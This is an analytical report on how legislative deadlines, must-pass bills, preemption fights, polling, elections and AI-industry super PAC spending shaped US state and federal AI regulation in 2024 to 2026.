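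Without the rule change, the negotiators would have had one day to settle hundreds of differences. After that, unless leaders suspended the rules again, the bill could have passed only in an informal session, where a single objection can block it. The extra five months kept the AI rules alive but removed the pressure to settle. The new deadline leaves less time than it appears to, because legislators must normally have 24 hours to read a compromise, and one filed after 8 p.m. on 4 January would come too late for a vote on the 5th. Even if the bill passed that late, the governor could let it die by not signing it, because the legislature that passed it would no longer exist to override her.

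### Colorado: a deadline that protected a strict law

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, is meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. It isn't an AI safety law in the sense used here, but it shows how a deadline works once a strict law has passed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | The legislature passes the act on the last day of its session |
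| 17 May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs it, with reservations, and asks legislators to improve it before it takes effect on 1 February 2026 |
| 5 May 2025 | The sponsor of a bill to revise the act abandons it, two days before adjournment |
| August 2025 | A special session moves the effective date to 30 June 2026 |
| March 2026 | Polis's working group proposes a narrower replacement |
| 13 May 2026 | Last day of the regular session |
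| 30 June 2026 | The postponed effective date |

In most of the other cases, a bill's opponents benefit if time runs out. In Colorado, running out of time helped the act's supporters, because the act would take effect unless legislators intervened. Businesses that wanted a weaker law had to get a bill through both chambers, while supporters only had to prevent an agreement. The revision failed in May 2025, which left the act unchanged.

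That failure was a serious problem for businesses because the law was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026. The next session would begin in mid-January, leaving less than three weeks to rewrite a complicated law. Legislators got another chance only because Polis called them back in August, mainly to deal with a budget shortfall. In that session, which lasted less than a week, technology companies, consumer groups and legislators still couldn't agree on a new text, but they agreed on a delay. The new date fell after the end of the 2026 session, which gave them one more full session to negotiate.

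The working group's plan would have replaced the act's rules for "high-risk" AI with narrower duties to disclose the use of automated decisions and notify the people affected. AI Law Wiki described pressure to reform the act before the May adjournment. On 21 April, with about three weeks left, the House passed a separate chatbot bill 40 to 24, which still needed time in the Senate.

The delay had already weakened Colorado's act, because its duties protected nobody while they were postponed and each postponement gave companies another session to lobby. Sponsors often accept a late effective date to win votes, as in Illinois, where audits of frontier developers don't begin until 2028. Colorado's experience suggests that this concession can be riskier than it seems, because opponents can use the intervening sessions to change the law.

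### Whether deadlines favor mild bills

Strictness does not seem to be the main reason bills miss session deadlines. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were both strict, and both passed in the last days of a session after leaders made time for them. Governors stopped or weakened them afterwards. Utah's HB 286 was much milder but ran out of time because it had a powerful opponent.

Bills without serious opponents can advance very late in a session because nobody wants to spend the remaining hours arguing. Tennessee's House passed its chatbot safety bill 90 to 0 three days before the session closed, according to AI Law Wiki, even though the bill allowed individuals to sue companies for damages.

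Deadlines probably favor mild bills indirectly, by helping whoever can cause delay. Strict bills usually attract more of these people because they cost companies more. Sponsors may also give up strict provisions in the final weeks to avoid losing the whole bill. Connecticut's legislature let broad AI bills fail in 2024 and 2025. In April 2026, two weeks before adjournment, its Senate passed a narrower one by 32 to 4. Four days later the governor's office, which had earlier raised concerns about a veto, signaled "qualified support". The resulting law did little about frontier developers beyond protecting their whistleblowers.

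The effect of the deadline is hard to separate from the effect of the opposition. Contested bills take longer to negotiate, so they are more likely to be unfinished when the session ends, but many of them would have failed even with unlimited time. The 13 bills stuck in Massachusetts support this view, since about four more months hadn't produced agreement on them. Simply counting the bills that die at adjournment would therefore overstate the effect of deadlines. A proper test would compare similar bills in states with different calendars, using a record of who opposed each bill and when.

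If the Massachusetts negotiators keep the safety frameworks and drop the audits in the last days before 5 January, that would be good evidence that a deadline can make a bill milder. If the whole economic development bill fails over housing or taxes, its AI rules will fail too, and the outcome will provide almost no evidence of how legislators or voters feel about AI.

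## Must-pass bills and the fight over state AI laws

Congress has fewer internal deadlines than most state legislatures, but it is just as short of time. Members introduce well over 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress, and only a few hundred become law. Many other measures pass only as part of a must-pass bill, one that leaders expect to enact in any case. In 2025 and 2026, both opponents of state AI laws and supporters of limits on chip exports tried to attach their proposals to must-pass bills.

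### Why Congress packs policy into a few bills

To end a filibuster, the Senate majority leader files a motion. The Senate votes on it two days later, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. Opponents can often make the leader do this twice, first to bring up the bill and then to pass it, which can take about a week. The leader also needs that time for nominations and spending bills.

Election years leave Congress even less time because members are away for most of August and October. In late September 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said that their talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled and that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports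 that Congress returned with very little time to settle both defense policy and Pentagon funding.

A measure that can't get its own floor time may do better inside another bill. In March 2024, the House voted 352 to 65 to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose access to American users, but the bill stalled in the Senate. In April, the House passed a revised version as part of a package with military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, and President Biden signed the package four days later.

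The main routes work differently:

| Route | Votes usually needed in the Senate | Main restriction | Who can remove a provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bill | 60 | Floor time | Committees, then the full chamber |
| Budget reconciliation | 51, or 50 and the vice president | The Byrd Rule, which bars provisions with only an incidental effect on the budget | A simple majority, on any senator's amendment |
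| Annual defense bill | 60 | Agreement among negotiators from both parties | Any of the main negotiators |
| Year-end spending bill | 60 | Agreement among party leaders before agencies run out of money | Any of the main negotiators |

Defense and spending bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and only reconciliation lowers that threshold. But members vote on the whole package, so a senator who dislikes one provision may accept it to get a military pay raise. A provision can therefore become law without a separate vote if a few negotiators support it.

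The same reasoning applies to the president. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wanted the defense money and would have to sign almost anything in the bill. West is probably right in most cases, but in December 2020 Trump vetoed the defense bill, partly because it didn't repeal a law that shields online platforms from lawsuits, and Congress overrode the veto.

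### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban had exceptions, including one for criminal law, but it would have covered most state AI laws, including frontier safety laws, and it put no federal rules in their place.

The bill was going through reconciliation, so the ban needed 51 Senate votes instead of 60, provided the Senate parliamentarian accepted it as a budget measure. Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that it was not a budget measure. The House had attached the ban to $500 million for updating the Commerce Department's computer systems, and he argued that blocking state regulation for a decade could not be a necessary condition of that spending.

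The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214, without a separate vote on AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known about the ban when she voted for the bill.

To get past the Byrd Rule, Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million for broadband and AI projects. The parliamentarian allowed this version, but Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to putting those grants at risk, and that some thought their own states had valuable AI laws.

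Cruz, who led the effort, agreed on a weaker five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying it could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk. She and three other senators, Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, proposed an amendment to remove the provision.

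The sponsors used reconciliation to avoid a filibuster, but the process also allowed opponents to force a vote on the moratorium. Before the Senate passes a reconciliation bill, it holds a "vote-a-rama", a long series of votes on amendments. Inside Privacy reports that this one lasted 27 hours. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

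The 99 to 1 result exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike his own provision. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes him acknowledging that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike, four Republicans were enough. Blackburn and Collins had already signed on to the amendment, and Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) had reported that Josh Hawley would do everything he could to remove the ban. Once a fourth was likely, the others had little reason to defend a lost provision. The rest of the bill passed 51 to 50, so Republican leaders also couldn't risk losing votes over the ban.

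### From the defense bill to an executive order

Republicans tried again within months. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language they hoped to put in the annual defense bill, which needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Negotiators left the language out of the final text, so neither chamber voted on it.

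On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. To overturn a state law, the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

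But a lawsuit can have an effect before any court rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement. He had wanted changes since 2024, so the lawsuits were probably not the main reason he signed it.

Later proposals in Congress would have displaced less state law:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
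|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House reconciliation bill | No enforcement for ten years | Passed the House |
| June 2025 | Senate version | Loss of access to $500 million for states that regulate | Struck, 99 to 1 |
| June 2025 | Cruz and Blackburn's compromise | Five years, with exceptions | Blackburn withdrew |
| Late 2025 | Language for the defense bill | Federal preemption | Left out |
| March 2026 | White House framework | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law by December |
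| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Three years of preemption | Became the narrower FRONTIER Act |
| November 2026 | Trahan's outline of a new version | Displaces only weaker state laws | No law by December |

A bipartisan AI draft proposes preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still hadn't agreed whether federal rules should displace state ones.

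### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that a company can't sensibly build a different AI model for each state. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, made this case at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said states may define AI products differently or impose conflicting duties, as when a law requires a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. A large company can hire lawyers to deal with this, but a small one might have to leave a state. Schruers also said preemption wasn't a goal in itself, and that the question was whether the country had a consistent approach.

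CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on CCIA's own assumptions. About 94% of the estimated benefit would therefore disappear if state laws don't slow adoption much.

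The argument about conflicting rules is stronger for chatbots and hiring software than for frontier safety, where New York has largely copied California. But catastrophic risks cross state lines, which is a good reason for federal rules. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, accepted this in the same debate but opposed broad preemption. He wanted states to keep control of matters such as child safety and fraud, and thought even three years was far too long to stop them from responding to new risks.

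### How pollsters asked about preemption

All the main polls found more opposition to preemption than support, but groups with a position on it paid for most of them. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online and led a coalition of 77 organizations against the moratorium, published its results in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). Results from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, appear in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a summary by the consumer group Public Citizen. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, polled the districts of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors and published the results in *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026).

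| Sponsor and pollster | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media and Echelon Insights, May 2025 | 1,022 voters | A provision in the budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years | 59% opposed; Republicans opposed it 50% to 31% |
| Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, November 2025, in Public Citizen | Voters | Preemption in the defense bill | 57% opposed, 19% in favor; Trump voters opposed it 43% to 25% |
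| Tech Oversight Project and Public Policy Polling, May 2026 | 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district, 637 in Trahan's | The representative's efforts to weaken laws on catastrophic risk | 56% and 63% opposed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A choice of positions on state authority | 16% would bar state AI laws, half would let states act until Congress does, 20% would let them act indefinitely |

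The Tech Oversight Project's result is the least informative, because few people will support a politician's effort to "weaken" protection from a catastrophe. Wording also matters in the Common Sense Media poll, where 81% of the people Echelon asked agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", 22 points more than the share who opposed the provision itself.

In the YouGov poll, about a third of Trump voters neither supported nor opposed preemption, so a Republican senator could probably have voted either way without much objection from them.

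The AI Policy Institute's question is the most useful because it separates two kinds of preemption. Only 20% of voters wanted states to keep their authority regardless of what Congress did. Half wanted states to act until Congress passed rules, and some of them might accept a federal law that replaced state laws. The polls are therefore good evidence that voters oppose blocking the states while there is no federal law, but much weaker evidence of how they would view a strong national standard. Blackburn drew the same distinction in 2025, when she said there could be no moratorium until Congress had passed a federal law.

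### Whether opinion stopped the moratorium

The public disliked the moratorium and the Senate removed it, which fits the idea that legislators respond to public opinion. A University of Massachusetts poll from April 2025 had found that 58% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, wanted strict regulation of AI. But *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, written by the political scientists who ran the poll (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues), left open what had motivated the senators.

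The House passed the moratorium in May, and the Senate struck it in July. Procedure explains this better than public opinion does, because only senators could vote on the provision separately. Echelon's poll came out a week after the House vote, and there is no sign of a large change in opinion between the two votes.

Other unpopular parts of the same bill became law, including large cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Republican leaders needed the savings to help pay for tax cuts, and they had enough votes to keep the Medicaid cuts. The moratorium would have saved little money and had powerful Republican opponents. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, according to Eichen and colleagues. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reported that a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys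 general also opposed it. These officials would have lost some of their power, so they had a reason to object regardless of public opinion.

The direct cause was very probably the split among Republicans, but public opinion may still have mattered indirectly by making it less risky for senators to break with Cruz. A governor is more likely to defend a popular law, and a senator can side with the governor more easily when voters don't mind. A case where voters opposed preemption but governors favored it would be a better test of public opinion's influence.

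### Chip limits in the 2027 defense bill

By 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the defense bill for fiscal 2027, and negotiators hadn't released its final text. They were close to including three bills on chips, though. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chair, had given the last approval needed on 3 December:

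- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after export.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

These are national-security measures, not AI safety bills as defined here, but they survived the stage where many provisions are dropped. A year earlier, negotiators had dropped a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Nvidia had much less influence by late 2026. In November, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. Lau and colleagues report that the episode strengthened the push for chip limits, which House leaders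 of both parties supported.

Popularity doesn't explain why the defense bill included chip limits but not model safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI. A guaranteed off switch had more support, from 83% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats, although respondents weren't given a counterargument on that question.

The chip bills also had the advantage of an obvious link to defense, and they raised no fight over preemption because states don't run export policy. They were further along, too. Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a House committee had approved the Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 in January, whereas H.R. 9917, the off-switch bill, never had a markup. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues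 that Republican leaders wanted to settle the terms before they lost their majorities. Democrats who wanted strict safety rules, however, could expect more votes the following January.

Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for keeping chip limits out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. The Business Times adds the objection that closing China to Nvidia would give its Chinese rival Huawei a protected market. The original Match Act would have banned chipmaking companies from servicing some machines in China, but the companies won a revision that lets them ask for permission.

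The bill could still fail because of disputes over total defense spending and military action against Iran, according to The Legal 500, although Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

Lack of time alone can't explain why model safety rules had to wait. In the same lame-duck session, the House voted 249 to 176 to give final approval to a nearly 500-page bill on permits for energy projects. Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk* reports that the bill would make data-center developers pay for power lines and other grid upgrades, at a possible cost of $6 billion a year. Congress was willing to impose large costs on the AI industry in a bill that the White House wanted and that members had worked on for years.

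### Stopping a measure and passing one

Supporters of a strict AI safety law have to get past every point where a few people, or even one, can block a bill. Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws needed four Republican senators to block it in July 2025 and a few negotiators to block it that December. Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's off-switch bill by himself.

The 99 to 1 vote is therefore weak evidence that the Senate would pass an AI safety law. A senator could vote to keep state laws, which left existing policy unchanged, without favoring any federal rule. In Gilens's data, about two-thirds of proposed policy changes did not happen within four years, so the moratorium would probably have failed even if it had been moderately popular.

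Opponents of preemption also have a disadvantage because they have to win every time. If each attempt to pass preemption had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would pass would be about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Once one passed, status quo bias would protect the law, and opponents would need a new act of Congress to repeal it.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that the Democratic majorities make a broad ban on state AI laws much less likely from January. But a safety bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and limits on state laws are one of the few things its sponsors can offer in return.

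## Elections, campaign money and the timing of action

An election can affect AI legislation by replacing the people at a veto point, as the November 2026 midterms did. An upcoming election can also make the people already there pay more attention to voters.

### Whether politicians follow opinion more closely before an election

The US Senate is convenient for studying the second effect because about a third of its seats are up every two years, so senators voting on the same bill face voters at different times. In *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms* (2014), Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi examined congressional votes on major trade bills since the 1970s. Supporting freer trade often loses a politician votes, and they found that senators in the last two years of their six-year terms were less likely to support it than senators with longer to go. The difference disappeared among senators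 who were retiring or held safe seats, which is good evidence that the approaching election caused it.

James Kuklinski's *Representativeness and Elections* (1978) compared the votes of California state legislators with their districts' votes on ballot propositions. State senators, who serve four-year terms, voted more in line with their districts as an election approached. Assembly members, who serve two-year terms, showed no such cycle.

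How closely presidents follow public opinion depends on the issue and on their popularity. Canes-Wrone and Shotts (2004), in *The Conditional Nature of Presidential Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, compared presidents' budget proposals with polls on government spending. Presidents followed opinion more closely on issues that people knew from everyday life. An approaching election mattered most when a president's approval rating was middling, probably because a very popular president can safely ignore voters. The first finding suggests that presidents may follow opinion more closely on data centers and electricity bills, which now affect many people directly, than on frontier AI safety, which most people have no everyday experience of.

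Events in 2026 fit this research loosely. Eleven of the twelve cosponsors of H.R. 9917, the off-switch bill, joined in the last seven weeks before the election, when every House seat was on the ballot. But cosponsoring a bill commits a member to very little. Rand Paul, who blocked Kennedy's off-switch bill that September, doesn't face voters until 2028. He has opposed federal regulation for so long, though, that he might have objected even if he had been up for reelection.

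Before an election, members also prefer to avoid votes that divide their supporters. Afterwards, some are leaving Congress and no longer need to please voters. Rothenberg and Sanders found in *Severing the Electoral Connection* (2000) that departing House members changed their voting more than those who were staying, and missed more votes. A lame-duck session after a landslide has many departing members. Some defeated Republicans might feel freer to support an AI safety bill, but others might miss the vote.

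### How much AI weighed in votes

Before 2026, AI was barely a voting issue. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, typically about 1% or less named technology of any kind. AP's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025) reported that economic worries dominated in a November 2025 survey of more than 17,000 voters in three states and New York City. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, about half of voters named the economy as the state's top issue, and about 2 in 10 named health care. The survey may understate concern about AI, since voters can't choose an issue that isn't on a pollster's list.

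By October 2026, pollsters were asking about AI directly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, in which nearly 7 in 10 wanted the federal government to do more to regulate AI and 61% opposed more data centers. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more regulation and 47% opposed more data centers, so the two opinions only partly overlap. Neither question measured how much the issue would affect anyone's vote.

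*AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey of about 500 likely voters in each state by the Republican firm Inquire. More than 7 in 10 said they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures. Answers to questions like this predict votes poorly, because respondents can say "more likely" about a candidate they already planned to support, or just to show that they like the policy. The polling memo doesn't disclose who paid for the survey.

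In the most widely quoted figure, from the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* breaks this down into 23% "crucial" and 33% "major", and reports that the economy, gasoline prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. A voter could call several issues crucial, so the 23% is not the share who voted mainly on AI.

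CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports much the same result, but American networks usually share exit-poll interviews, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. Early exit-poll figures can also change because pollsters later adjust them to match the actual results, as Edwards-Levy (2025) explained about the previous year's polls in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*.

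The bigger problem is that the NBC question joined AI with data centers. An August survey of 1,000 adults helps to separate the two. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that 65% opposed data centers in their communities. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. If the same share applied to NBC's 56%, AI itself would have weighed heavily with about 7% of voters (0.13 × 56). That is probably too low, because a person who complains about water use may also worry about AI. CBS found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also tended to oppose a local data center.

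It's also unclear how many votes the issue changed. In the August survey, opponents of data centers preferred Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%, and some of the difference remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people may adopt their preferred candidate's view of data centers instead of choosing a candidate because of it. CBS found that most Republicans opposed having a data center in their area and still voted Republican.

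The election gave legislators good evidence that voters would punish support for an unpopular data center, but much weaker evidence that they would punish a vote against an off switch.

### The rival campaign funds

AI companies and investors had tried to shape the election through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light federal rules that override state laws. By the end of March 2026, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Leading the Future works through a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission.

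Public First, its main rival, wants stricter safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the group $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates backed by the AI industry. The fight was therefore partly between AI companies, each with a commercial interest in the rules (HR NEWS, 2026).

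Totals for the two networks differ because they count different things:

| What the figure counts | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money the network says it raised | Over $140 million by April | Not given | Axios |
| Money raised by the nonprofit arm | Not disclosed | $80 million | Scripps News |
| Money spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million | NDTV Profit |
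| Spending on general-election races by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million | HR NEWS |
| Congressional candidates backed, and elected | 48, of whom 41 won | 17, of whom 10 won | NDTV Profit |

The first three rows come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

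Official records account for only a little over half of the $140 million that Leading the Future claimed. NOTUS (2026) reports that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Leading the Future's Federal Election Commission filing for that period lists receipts of $50.3 million (Leading the Future, 2026). The next filing adds $25.2 million for the first quarter of 2026 (Leading the Future, 2026), for a total of $75.5 million. Much of the rest may have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Some may have been pledged but not paid, since NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed" and Brockman later backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million.

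Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, alleges in a complaint that Think Big and American Mission routed nearly all their payments through shell companies. If so, their filings show which candidates the money supported or opposed, but not who was ultimately paid to do the work.

### The Bores race and the retreat

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) lists $8.16 million in spending against him. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, while HR NEWS puts the figure at $13.2 million, based on federal records. Bores lost the June Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by about four points.

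The race was a poor test of what voters thought of AI safety. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and Governor Hochul and the retiring incumbent both supported him, as did a separate super PAC that spent $10 million. The side that spent more on the AI dispute lost. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as the AI industry's enemy.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, and then largely stopped. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash, so it could have spent more.

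Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers. Leading the Future gave a different explanation, that it considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Research gives this some support. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on general-election choices. Party loyalty decides most of those votes, but it can't help voters choose between two Democrats in a primary.

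Both explanations could be true. Leading the Future had planned from the start to concentrate on primaries, but backlash better explains why donors left. Brockman withdrew his second gift amid protests from OpenAI employees over the Bores race, and the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from it in October.

In its largest bet on a competitive general election, two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

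### What win rates can prove

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races (41 of 48) and Public First's won 59% (10 of 17). Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't mean that it spent its money better.

Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 43 wins (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5 = 43.2), a win rate of 90%, even if its money has no effect.

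Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake's spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

Even the results of competitive races show little about the effect of spending, because a group may choose candidates who are already gaining or try to rescue ones who are in trouble. In 2026 a national swing to the Democrats also defeated many Republicans whom AI money had supported. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without the spending, or persuade a group to choose at random where to advertise.

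The ads make it even harder to tell whether a win reflects voters' views on AI policy. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to talk about issues such as the economy and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 video campaigns. Leading the Future supported both a Utah Democrat, whom one ad praised for fighting "against MAGA" (Trump's movement), and a Texas Republican, whom another ad called a "MAGA warrior".

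The money could still affect legislation if members of Congress fear being targeted as Bores was. That effect would be hard to measure, because it would consist of bills that nobody introduces. Candidates who benefit from the money don't seem to reliably support the donors' positions. The network spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose. But a group that mainly wants to prevent strict laws doesn't need many reliable allies. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

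### Ballot measures

Voters can sometimes decide a question directly, without a committee chair or governor able to block it. In November 2026, ten states had a total of 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centers, according to a count that The Free Press Journal attributes to Ballotpedia and CNBC. Ohio had 21 of them. Voters took the restrictive side in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts differ slightly because trackers include different measures and some results came in late.

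These results are stronger evidence of opposition than a poll, because voters were deciding on real measures for their own towns, ranging from construction bans to nonbinding advisory votes. But measures get onto the ballot mostly where opponents are already organized, so 40 wins out of 41 doesn't mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. A town can also reject a data center and still use AI services that run elsewhere. A vote on safety rules for frontier developers would involve different tradeoffs and arguments.

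California came closer to a statewide vote on AI. After Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots in October 2025, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot initiative on the subject. OpenAI proposed a rival initiative, and in January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals into one measure that included independent safety audits. They then sought legislation instead. SB 1119, the chatbot law that Newsom signed in September 2026, also requires audits, so the threat of a ballot measure may have helped produce a fairly strict law. But child safety was popular enough that legislators might have passed it anyway.

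California's rules encourage such trades. Sponsors can withdraw an initiative even after it qualifies, up to 131 days before the election, a deadline that fell on 25 June in 2026. Companies often prefer a bill because legislators can amend it later, while changing a law that voters have passed may require another public vote. In 2018, a real-estate developer who had gathered enough signatures for a privacy initiative offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a privacy law. Both chambers passed one unanimously on the last day for withdrawing the initiative, and the governor signed it within hours.

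Unlike most deadlines in state legislatures, the one in that case helped the people who wanted a stricter law. A similar trade over an off switch is possible in principle, but only about half the states allow citizens to put laws on the ballot. New York doesn't, and there is no national ballot initiative.

### What the midterms change in 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but some veto points will hardly change:

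| Veto point | Before the election | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee chairs and floor schedule | Republicans | Democrats |
| Republican senators needed to end a filibuster, if every Democrat agrees | 13 | 4 |
| Republican senators needed to override a veto, if every Democrat agrees | 20 | 11 |
| President | Trump | Trump |
| Democratic governors | 24 | 30 |

The change of committee chairs may matter most at first. A Democratic chair can hold a markup on an AI safety bill without asking the other party, so legislators will find it harder to support a bill publicly while it sits in committee. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's AI Act, will both join the House. They will bring expertise, but as new members they will not chair committees.

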